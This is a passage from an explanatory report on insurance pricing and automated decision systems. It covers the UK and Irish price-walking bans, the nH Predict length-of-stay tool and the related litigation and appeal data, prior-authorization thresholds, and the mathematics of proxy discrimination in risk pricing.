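*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) examined policies from 16 home insurers with about 80 percent of the home market and 13 motor insurers with about 57 percent of the motor market. Each insurer supplied records for roughly a tenth of its customers from January 2019 to March 2024. All four economists who wrote the paper work for the FCA, so the regulator was evaluating its own rule, although an outside academic reviewed the work. The table gives average prices, not adjusted for inflation.

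| | New customers, before | New customers, after | Existing customers, before | Existing customers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £222.36 | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £569.38 | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. The average price for existing customers fell by only 49 pence, but this was still an improvement for them because insurers' expected claims costs rose sharply over the same period.

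Existing motor insurance customers paid £20.76 less than new ones before the ban and £109.19 less after it. The FCA counts the wider gap as a success because long-standing motor customers tend to be cheaper to insure. Insurers had earned higher margins on them before the ban, when they paid nearly as much as new customers. After the ban, expected margins rose much less with each year of loyalty in both home and motor insurance. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the pandemic and inflation also affected prices during this period.

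Insurers still earned somewhat higher margins on customers who had stayed longer. When FCA supervisors investigated individual insurers, they mostly found technical errors or accepted the company's explanation. One explanation they accepted is that people who choose a policy for reasons other than price are more likely to renew. If an insurer earns a higher margin on such people from the start, its average margin rises with customer loyalty even if it follows the rule. An insurer can still earn more from customers it expects to stay, as long as it would charge similar new customers the same price.

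### Did the ban lower prices overall?

The ban applied to every insurer on the same day, which left no untouched group for comparison. The economists instead compared policies by how much price walking there had been before the ban. They grouped policies with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group g, they estimated π_g, the amount by which the insurer's margin, as a share of the price, rose with each extra year of loyalty. They then fitted this equation to the price of each policy i:

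price_i = α_g + τ_t + β × π_g × After_i + ε_i

Here α_g captures lasting differences between groups, τ_t captures anything that affected all prices in a given month, such as general inflation, and ε_i is the remaining error. After_i is 1 for policies that started after the ban took effect and 0 for earlier ones. A negative β means prices in groups with more price walking before the ban fell relative to prices in other groups.

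For motor insurance, β was −247. The published results imply that the average π fell by about 0.027, and multiplying the two gives an estimated fall of £6.63 per policy (95 percent confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59). Chan and colleagues put the savings at about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had forecast £2.5 billion for motor insurance. In home insurance, the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on average prices.

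The motor figure is the evaluation's main causal result, but it is not robust. The FCA's annex gives five estimates for all motor customers together. All five are negative, but only the main one, which excludes the most extreme prices, is statistically significant. Keeping every price, or adding controls such as the customer's age and area, gives an estimate that could be due to chance.

The method also assumes that the ban did not change prices in groups with little price walking, and the FCA says it can't be fully confident of this. If insurers recovered lost income by raising prices there, the calculation would overstate the savings. Many insurers also changed their pricing before the deadline, which could make the measured effect too small. For new motor customers alone, the economists estimated that prices in groups with more price walking fell relative to those in other groups. This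 is especially hard to explain because the ban was supposed to reduce new customers' discounts.

Between 2020 and 2022, the share of policies that customers did not renew the following year fell from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and rose from 39 to 40 percent in motor insurance. Newer customers left more often and long-standing customers less often, as the FCA had predicted. This evidence is correlational, so the ban may not have caused the changes. Some of those who left may also have given up insurance rather than switched.

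### Thinner cover

Another concern was that insurers would keep prices down by removing features from policies, a practice called *hollowing out*. The number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, almost tripled after the ban began, according to data from the comparison site Go.Compare cited by Chan and colleagues.

The FCA found no hollowing out in its sample. Its economists checked seven common features in each market, such as windscreen cover for cars and emergency repairs for homes. The shares of policies that included each feature, offered it as an add-on or left it out barely changed. Other measures of quality were mixed. Average payouts were stable until 2023, but many later claims were still unsettled. Cover limits rose for most home customers, but the compulsory excess rose in motor insurance. The evaluation reached no overall conclusion on quality, and none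 of these comparisons shows what the ban caused.

The feature check is also weaker than it looks. A quarter of the sampled firms had not offered essentials policies by 2024, and two others had introduced them before the ban, so the sample could easily miss growth elsewhere in the market. Any such growth might not be a response to the ban, since household costs were rising and more people may have wanted cheap insurance.

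There is little sign that insurers shifted charges to extras. Average spending on add-ons, credit and fees, after discounts, rose from £30.44 to £30.94 in home insurance and from £47.05 to £49.15 in motor insurance. These figures are the total price minus the price of the core policy.

### New products for new customers

The FCA describes two ways insurers might use new products or brands to avoid the rule. In *brand cycling*, an insurer attracts customers to a cheap brand, later raises the price for all of them, and uses another brand to compete for new customers. In *tiered pricing*, it renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sells a cheaper "Bronze" version to new customers. The evaluation doesn't measure how common either practice is, and the FCA says it must judge each case individually.

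*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of substitution. It uses 8 million car insurance enquiries made from 2019 to 2023 on Compare the Market, a large price comparison site. After the ban, the third of insurers with the most existing customers increased their range by about 50 percent, from roughly four products each to six. Other insurers' ranges barely changed. The two groups had not been diverging before the ban, so the ban is a plausible cause.

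Prices also changed as expected from the invented insurer's options. As soon as the ban took effect, products with many existing customers of a particular type became less competitively priced for new customers of that type. The researchers compared quotes offered to the same shopper, so general inflation can't explain the result.

Some of the people the rule was meant to protect lost introductory discounts. Coen and colleagues used earlier searches to predict which buyers would not shop around again the next year. These buyers were more likely to be young, to have cheap cars, or to be out of work because of illness or disability. The cheapest quotes for this group rose relative to other people's as the ban approached, then leveled off. Insurers likely raised them because they had less to gain from attracting customers whose prices they could no longer raise at each renewal.

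Even after the ban, the median customer in the study would have paid 40 percent more by keeping last year's product than by switching to the cheapest one available. Part of this gap may reflect features or brands that people were willing to pay for. Subtracting the gap each customer had accepted a year earlier still left a median of more than 20 percent. The gap was larger if the customer's insurer had launched a new product in the meantime, and the increase came from products in the insurer's own range, as in the last row of the invented example.

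The study has no comparable figure from before the ban, so its 40 percent figure doesn't show that the ban failed. Its sample also includes only people who bought through the site and searched there again a year later. Even with old and new products combined, the FCA's margin figures show a much weaker link between loyalty and profit. New products therefore seem to have undone only part of the reform's effect.

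### Ireland kept the new-customer discount

Ireland banned price walking six months after the UK but set the cap at a different point. Under the rule described in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank implements new Insurance Regulations* (2022), insurers can't charge a customer renewing for the second or later time more than an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. They can still offer new customers a discount and remove it at the first renewal. The regulator wanted to preserve competition and give people a reason to switch.

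The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023) compared what customers paid with the technical premium, here the expected cost of the policy. A ratio of 1.00 means the price exactly covers that cost.

| | New customer | First renewal | Nine or more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2017–2019 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Home, late 2022 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Car, 2017–2019 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
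| Car, late 2022 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

For a home policy with an expected cost of €500, the 2022 ratios give prices of €450 for a new customer, €495 at the first renewal and €540 after nine years. The earlier ratios give €445, €510 and €675. The increase at the first renewal fell from €65 to €45, and the later increase fell from €165 to €45. In car insurance, the later increase almost disappeared, but new customers went from paying 2 percent less than their expected cost to paying 5 percent more.

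The Central Bank of Ireland concluded in its review that the ban was working and had caused no unintended consequences. However, its price data after the ban cover only October to December 2022, too short a period to show whether insurers would later redesign their products. The share of customers who switched rose from 18.3 percent in the first half of 2022 to 21.1 percent in the second, but the regulator warned that this might be seasonal. The review also doesn't estimate how much the ban itself changed average prices, so it can't show whether Irish customers gained more than British ones.

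## What do claims and coverage systems optimize?

After selling a policy, an insurer still has to decide which treatment or damage to pay for. One of the best-documented systems for such decisions is nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy to people leaving the hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They reported that the program uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with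 a predicted length of stay and a target discharge date.

An algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of nursing home care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage that care, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. According to medical notes from that month, she could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The judge ruled only on her bill and did not assess the algorithm.

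A forecast based on past stays reflects what happened to other patients, which may differ from what those patients needed. Ross and Herman note that nursing homes earned high margins for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, sometimes billing for unnecessary care. Records from those years would overstate need, while records of patients whose insurers stopped paying too early would understate it.

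### How an average becomes a limit

Even a perfect forecast of the average can do harm if an insurer uses it as a limit. Suppose 100 patients look identical to the model but fall into five equal groups that need 8, 12, 16, 20 and 29 days of care. The average is 17, so a well-calibrated model predicts 17 days for everyone. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, the 40 patients in the last two groups lose a total of 300 days of care they need.

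The patients who recover quickly still go home early, so the average stay drops to 14 days. If the insurer retrained the model on these shortened stays, it would predict 14 days for the next 100 patients. A 14-day limit would then reduce the average to 12.4 days. In the data, patients would seem to need less and less care, although their needs had not changed.

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), which reviewed STAT's series, naviHealth gave case managers a goal of keeping nursing home stays within 3 percent of the projected days and later narrowed the margin to 1 percent. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards calls the 1 percent figure an overall target and says that employees who did not follow the predictions closely could lose their jobs.

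The effect of such a target depends heavily on how managers calculate it. If they compare each patient's stay with the 17-day prediction, a stay must fall within one percent of 17 days, or about four hours, and none of the 100 invented patients needs a stay that close to 17 days. If they compare the average stay with the average prediction, staff could give all 100 patients exactly the care they needed and still meet the target.

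The average for a small caseload would be much harder to keep on target. If a case manager had 50 patients drawn at random from a large population like this one, and let each stay as long as necessary, chance alone would put the average outside the 1 percent band about seven times in eight. A manager who met the target every month would almost certainly be adjusting stays to fit the forecast.

Shorter stays also saved money. NaviHealth originally offered to manage insurers' patients for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital and share any savings with the insurers. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare who founded the company, told STAT that the concept was sound because it cut wasteful spending, and that he did not believe the algorithms had restricted necessary care. He sold his stake in 2015 and said he did not know how UnitedHealth used the tool.

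### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict helps people plan and that doctors decide what to cover. It gives the most detailed version of this reply in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the forecast to prepare for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If they are unsure whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to that patient without relying on nH Predict.

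According to the filing, coordinators also consult nH Predict when they set the date of a patient's next coverage review, although they make the final choice. The forecast can therefore affect coverage even if no doctor looks at it.

Suppose two patients both need 25 days of care. The model predicts 16 days for the first, whose coordinator schedules reviews on days 16, 19 and 22. It predicts 24 days for the second, who has a single review on day 24. If the physicians reviewing the cases are equally careful with both patients and wrongly end coverage in 10 percent of reviews, the first patient has a 27 percent chance of losing care too early because of the three reviews, compared with 10 percent for the second.

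Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's account. Two days before she received her denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. But she belonged to another company's plan, and the denial came in June 2019, a month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth. Her case shows that a naviHealth doctor once used the forecast to support a denial, but not how often that happened or whether it happened at UnitedHealth.

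The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict reduced coverage of care after hospital stays by 13 percent. If that estimate is right, the tool affects what insurers cover as well as helping families plan. Whether the reduction harmed patients depends on how much of the lost care they needed.

### Where the Lokken case stands

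Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other customers sued in November 2023. Their original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1 percent target to limit employees' freedom to depart from the forecast.

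In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but it let two contract claims continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made them instead. The court will therefore examine whether the company kept its promise, and does not have to decide whether the forecasts were accurate or whether any patient needed more care.

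None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's appeals process, which patients usually have to do before they can sue. The judge excused them because they alleged that completing it was practically impossible. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to a final ruling. The judge had to assume these allegations were true at this stage, so the decision does not confirm them. According to the opinion, UnitedHealth also denied any use of nH Predict. In its 2026 filing, however, the company describes how coordinators use the tool and denies only that it determines coverage.

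UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Elkins, the magistrate judge supervising that process, refused in *Order* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over a broad set of internal documents, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reported.

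The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums and compensation for lost benefits. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that customers paid for human review and received a less valuable product. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging prices a company has filed with a regulator. Farmers made a similar argument about its car premiums in California. On September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add this defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the *Minute Entry* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota.

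She also told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected customers. Under that order, the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. The central allegation, that nH Predict replaced doctors, remains untested.

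### Why a 90 percent reversal rate is not an error rate

The best-known number from the lawsuit, nH Predict's "90 percent error rate", refers to the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. According to Potter, they also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

With 10,000 denials, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients did not appeal, and the reversal rate doesn't show how many of them should have kept their coverage. The table assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake and that the two denials upheld on appeal were correct.

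| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials among all 10,000 | Overall share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 517 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5,008 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90% |

All four rows have the same 90 percent reversal rate. The overall figure would be 90 percent only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone the insurer denied, which is unlikely. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which makes the reversal rate too high as an estimate for everyone else. But an appeal also takes energy, and a patient who is very ill or has no family nearby may give up despite a strong case, which pushes the estimate in the other direction.

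Reversals are also an imperfect label for mistakes. KFF Health News describes a man who lost two appeals and whose insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing on his third. The insurer might have recognized a mistake or wanted to avoid the hearing. Failed appeals can mislead too. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare customer with a broken leg, had orders to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. Her predicted stay was 15 days, and the company stopped paying soon afterward. STAT reported that she lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered full payment of a bill of almost $40,000. If she had stopped after the second appeal, her denial would have been counted as correct under a measure based on reversals.

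nH Predict forecasts how many days a patient will stay, so its error is the difference between the predicted and actual stay, measured across all patients, including those whose coverage nobody questioned. Even the true share of wrong denials would not measure that error. In the group of 100 patients, the forecast had no error on average, but using it as a limit still took care away from 40 of them.

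Because few patients appeal, appeals also give the insurer poor feedback. Suppose it can deny the last $6,000 of care to either of two patients who need it equally. The first has a 50 percent chance of appealing and the second a 2 percent chance, and 95 percent of appeals succeed. The insurer can expect to save $3,150 by denying the first patient and $5,886 by denying the second. A system that learned from money saved after appeals would favor denying people who are unlikely to appeal, much as a demand model can favor higher prices for customers who are unlikely to leave. The Lokken plaintiffs make the simpler allegation that UnitedHealth knew very few patients would appeal.

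### What the inspector general found

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports with better data on appeals in June 2026. They cover *prior authorization*, in which the insurer must approve care before it begins, at 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The organizations denied 12 percent of these requests, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the organizations reversed 95 percent of those they appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

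NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when organizations reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. When its denials were appealed, 97 percent were reversed. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and said that the reversals raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

The report covers refusals to admit patients, while nH Predict forecasts how long admitted patients will stay, so this finding does not confirm the plaintiffs' 90 percent. UnitedHealth also says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG studied. If that is true, nH Predict played no part in these refusals at UnitedHealth's plans.

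The second report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, gives the appeal rates for all three kinds of care. Multiplying these by the reversal rates gives the share of all denials that the insurers later reversed.

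| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | about 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | about 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | about 13% |

When appealed, denials of nursing facility care were reversed more than twice as often as other denials, but the gap is much smaller when reversals are measured as a share of all denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of the nursing facility denials were wrong. The true share can't be determined from these data because four out of five denials were never appealed.

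The three largest organizations denied expensive care more often than their competitors. MedCity News (2026) reported that denial rates for long-term care hospitals were 80 percent at CVS Health, 72 percent at Humana, 71 percent at UnitedHealth and 42 percent at the others. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate was 66 percent at UnitedHealth and 41 percent at the smaller organizations. Differences in the patients might explain part of these gaps. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out why the rates varied so much, but CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree.

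KFF offers another explanation for the 95 percent reversal rate. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny many requests and reverse almost every denial that is appealed. The reversal rate would then partly reflect how the insurer protects its rating. The initial denials still delayed patients' care by an average of five to six days.

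Appeals are rare across Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials that year, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

### Targets outside the model

NaviHealth's 1 percent goal was an instruction to staff, so nobody could have found it by examining nH Predict. EviCore, which is owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews prior authorization requests for many insurers. In October 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm scored each request by how likely EviCore was to approve it. Requests with high enough scores were approved automatically, and the rest went to nurses and doctors. EviCore could change the score needed for automatic approval, a setting outside the model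 that some insiders called "the dial".

Here is how such a dial could work with 10,000 invented requests and accurate scores:

| Score | Requests | Share that reviewers would approve | Denials if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or higher | 6,000 | 98% | 120 |
| 75% to just under 95% | 3,000 | 85% | 450 |
| Under 75% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

The company denies 500 requests if it reviews only those that score under 75 percent, and 950 if it reviews all those under 95 percent. Denials nearly double even though the model and the reviewers' standards stay the same. An auditor who tested the accuracy of the scores would get the same result at either threshold.

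A higher threshold might help patients if the extra reviews caught unsafe or useless procedures, and it might also save the insurer money. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's salespeople promised to save insurers three dollars for every dollar they spent, and that under some contracts the company earned more when spending on care fell. EviCore replied that it uses current medical evidence to make sure patients get the care they need and avoid the care they don't. The algorithm could approve requests but not deny them. That safeguard holds at both settings in the example, because a person makes all 950 denials.

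Cigna's own system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers a test or treatment acceptable, and flags mismatches. In March 2023, the same two news organizations reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

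The target could enter this system through the choice of tests on the list. The reporters described an internal proposal to add a test of the autonomic nervous system, and Cigna expected the addition to save about $2.4 million a year. An insurer can have good medical reasons to restrict a test. But if it adds restrictions where the expected savings are largest, savings influence what the system restricts, even though the software only matches codes.

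Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. A patient whose claim is denied may still get a bill. Customers have sued over the system, and Potter reports that Cigna is contesting the case. No court has found that Cigna's doctors broke the law by denying claims this way.

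### A discount for haggling

Car insurers face a similar choice when a car is too badly damaged to be worth repairing. If Ana's collision wrecks her car, her policy covers its actual cash value, roughly what it would have sold for just before the accident. There was no sale, so the insurer's software estimates that value from the prices of similar cars advertised nearby, adjusted for differences such as mileage. Some valuation reports then subtract a percentage because buyers often bargain. Reports prepared for State Farm called this the "typical negotiation adjustment", and Progressive used a similar "projected sold adjustment".

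If a car like Ana's is advertised for $20,000 and the adjustment is 5 percent, the report values it at $19,000. This is fair if such cars sell for 5 percent less than advertised. But if the local dealers don't bargain, Ana is $1,000 short of what she needs to replace her car.

The size of the adjustment depends on which sales the software counts. Suppose ten similar cars are each advertised for $20,000. Six sell for that price and four sell for $19,000. The average discount over all ten is $400, or 2 percent. Over only the four discounted cars, it is $1,000, or 5 percent. Customers suing Progressive alleged that its software supplier made this kind of error by leaving out cars that sold at or above the advertised price. An average that leaves out those sales can be calculated correctly and still measure only how much people save when they succeed in bargaining.

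Most of the rulings so far concern whether customers can sue as a group. In *Jama v. State Farm* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states revived a class of Washington drivers challenging the negotiation adjustment, but not a second class challenging adjustments for each car's condition. In 2025, three other federal appeals courts rejected class actions over Progressive's adjustment, in *Drummond*, *Schroeder* and *Freeman*.

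The disagreement is partly about what a customer has to prove. Suppose Ana and another driver each receive $19,000 after a $1,000 deduction. Ana's car was worth $20,000, so she is owed $1,000. The other car had hail damage that the report missed and was worth $18,500, so its owner received $500 too much. If the legal question is whether the insurer paid less than the car was worth, a court has to examine each car. If state rules forbid the deduction, one set of evidence may settle the question for everyone.

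A court that denies class treatment has therefore not decided that the valuations were right. Ana could still be owed $1,000, and the adjustment could be too large on average. But few people will hire a lawyer and an appraiser to recover $1,000, so the ruling may mean nobody ever tests the percentage in court.

### Does human review change the outcome?

Regulators have mostly responded to automated denials in health insurance by requiring individual assessment and a human decision. Under a rule that CMS adopted in April 2023 and applied to coverage from January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those settle whether care is covered, and must consider each patient's circumstances. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, CMS explained that a plan may use an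 algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition.

A similar California law took effect in January 2025 for the health plans the state regulates. Under the law, an automated tool can't base its decision only on data about a group, and only a physician or other qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary. States generally can't impose such rules on Medicare Advantage plans, for the same reason that most of the Lokken claims failed.

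These rules would forbid what Security Health Plan allegedly did to Frances Walter, if it followed the forecast without assessing her. They do less to restrict the other mechanisms. A coordinator can still use a forecast to decide how often to schedule reviews, and a company can still change a setting to send more requests to its doctors. Neither rule sets a minimum time for a review or bars employers from judging reviewers by how closely they match a prediction.

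It is also uncertain whether review prevents wrong denials. HHS OIG's figures come from June 2024, when the federal rule had been in force for five months. Plans were already required to have a qualified professional review each medical denial, yet they reversed 95 percent of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed. Unless plans reversed correct denials to avoid independent review, the first review had not prevented these wrong denials. Without comparable figures from before 2024, nobody can tell whether the rule reduced the number of wrong denials.

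Reviewers may also leave an automated ranking largely unchanged, as the hospital doctors in Obermeyer's study mostly did. An insurer could test this for coverage decisions by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to see the length-of-stay forecast and hiding it from the rest. Independent clinicians could then judge a sample of both groups' approvals and denials. Including cases that nobody appealed would avoid the main weakness of the reversal rate.

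Public data may eventually help. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed prior authorization figures from each plan, broken down by type of service, and expects to require them from 2027. KFF expects the figures to take several years to become available.

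## When does an accurate risk model discriminate by proxy?

A pricing model can predict the right outcome, have no hidden aim and still charge people partly according to race or sex. Suppose a car insurer trains its model on claims costs, leaves out any forecast of who will renew, and deletes every record of a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race or sex for which the law restricts different treatment. If that characteristic is related both to claims and to customers' addresses or jobs, the model will still pick up part of its effect. *Proxy discrimination* means treating people differently based on an input that is predictive partly because it is linked to a protected characteristic.

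### Three prices for the same customers

Let Y be a customer's claims for the year, X the characteristics the insurer may use, and D the protected one. The *best-estimate price* uses all of the information:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

This is the most accurate price, but it discriminates directly, because two people who differ only in D can pay different amounts. The *unawareness price* leaves D out:

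μ(X) = E[Y | X]

Leaving D out does not remove its influence, because the unawareness price can also be written as a weighted average of best-estimate prices:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x), summed over the groups d

The weights are each group's share of the people with characteristics x. If the shares change with x, the price can change too, even if x has no effect on claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, proposed using the same weights, P*(d), for every customer. This gives the *discrimination-free price*:

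h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

Suppose drivers in group A have expected claims of $400 a year and drivers in group B $600, wherever they live. The north of a city is 80 percent group B and the south is 20 percent. A model that uses only the area predicts 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560 in the north and $440 in the south. Both predictions match the area's average claims. But a group A driver who moves from the south to the north pays $120 more without becoming any riskier. If the model instead gives the two groups equal weight in both areas, the price is $500 in each.

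Now suppose that the roads in the north are worse and add $50 to every driver's expected claims there.

| Price | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, group A | $450 | $400 |
| Best estimate, group B | $650 | $600 |
| Unawareness | $610 | $440 |
| Discrimination-free | $550 | $500 |

The unawareness prices differ by $170, of which $50 comes from the roads and $120 from the mix of groups. The discrimination-free prices differ only by the $50. Deleting area from the model would have removed both parts of the difference.

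To calculate this price, the insurer needs to know which group its past customers belonged to. This is difficult in the European Union, where the ban on pricing by sex also covers indirect use, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing*. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* reports that many EU insurers don't collect data on sex, which prevents direct discrimination but leaves them unable to correct indirect discrimination this way. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explores a workaround that uses records of the characteristic altered to protect privacy.

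Someone also has to choose the weights. If each area has 1,000 customers, prices based on equal weights bring in $1,050,000, which exactly matches the expected claims. If a regulator gave group B a weight of 30 percent to match its share of the national population, the prices would fall to $510 and $460, and the insurer would collect $80,000 less than it expects to pay in claims.

### Unequal average prices

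Even without proxy discrimination, the two groups can pay different prices on average. For the same 2,000 customers, with the bad roads included, the averages are:

| Price | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $410 | $640 | $230 |
| Unawareness | $474 | $576 | $102 |
| Discrimination-free | $510 | $540 | $30 |
| One price for everyone | $525 | $525 | $0 |

The $30 difference remains because more of group B lives where the roads are bad. Removing it would mean ignoring the roads or charging group A more in some other way.

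*Disparate impact* is a legal term for a policy that burdens one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. At a workshop described in *When algorithms set your premium* (Huang 2026), two actuaries defined a similar term, *disproportionate impact*, more narrowly as a difference in average premiums after controlling for risk. If risk means expected cost, the best-estimate price passes that test because everyone pays their expected cost. The discrimination-free price fails it and disadvantages group A, whose northern drivers cost $450 but pay $550. A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of difference to prevent before choosing a test.

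Researchers have proposed many other definitions of fairness. These are the main ones in the insurance literature:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Each group pays the same on average |
| Conditional demographic parity | Groups pay the same on average among people who match on a list of approved factors |
| Equalized odds | Among people with the same actual claims, prices don't depend on group |
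| Predictive parity | Among people charged the same price, claims don't depend on group |
| Fairness through awareness | Similar customers pay similar prices |
| Counterfactual fairness | A customer's price would be the same if that person had belonged to the other group |

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by Lindholm's team, gives an example of a price that involves no proxy discrimination but fails strict versions of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. One characteristic, X₁, determines a customer's average claims, and another, X₂, affects only how widely the claims vary. Once the insurer knows both, the protected characteristic doesn't help predict claims, so the natural price is X₁. But the protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ in this insurer's portfolio, which is enough to violate demographic parity.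 A second insurer whose customers showed no such correlation could charge the same price and satisfy demographic parity.

The failure of predictive parity is less troubling than it sounds, because both groups have the same average claims at any given price, so the price is well calibrated within each group. The strict version fails because it requires the whole distribution of claims to match, and the groups differ only in how much their claims vary. Equalized odds is also a strange standard for car insurance, because it compares people with the same actual claims. Most drivers make no claim in a given year, so it would group careful drivers with reckless ones who had been lucky.

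### Will a model always find a proxy?

The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argue that predictive models will use proxies without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors. If group membership predicts claims but isn't one of the model's inputs, any input related to group membership helps reduce those errors. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* cites Prince and Schwarcz (2019) as warning that this kind of bias is often unintentional and hard to detect. According to Huang, Schwarcz told the 2026 workshop that machine-learning models will inevitably use proxies for protected status wherever that status is actuarially predictive, and that banning suspect traits is no longer enough.

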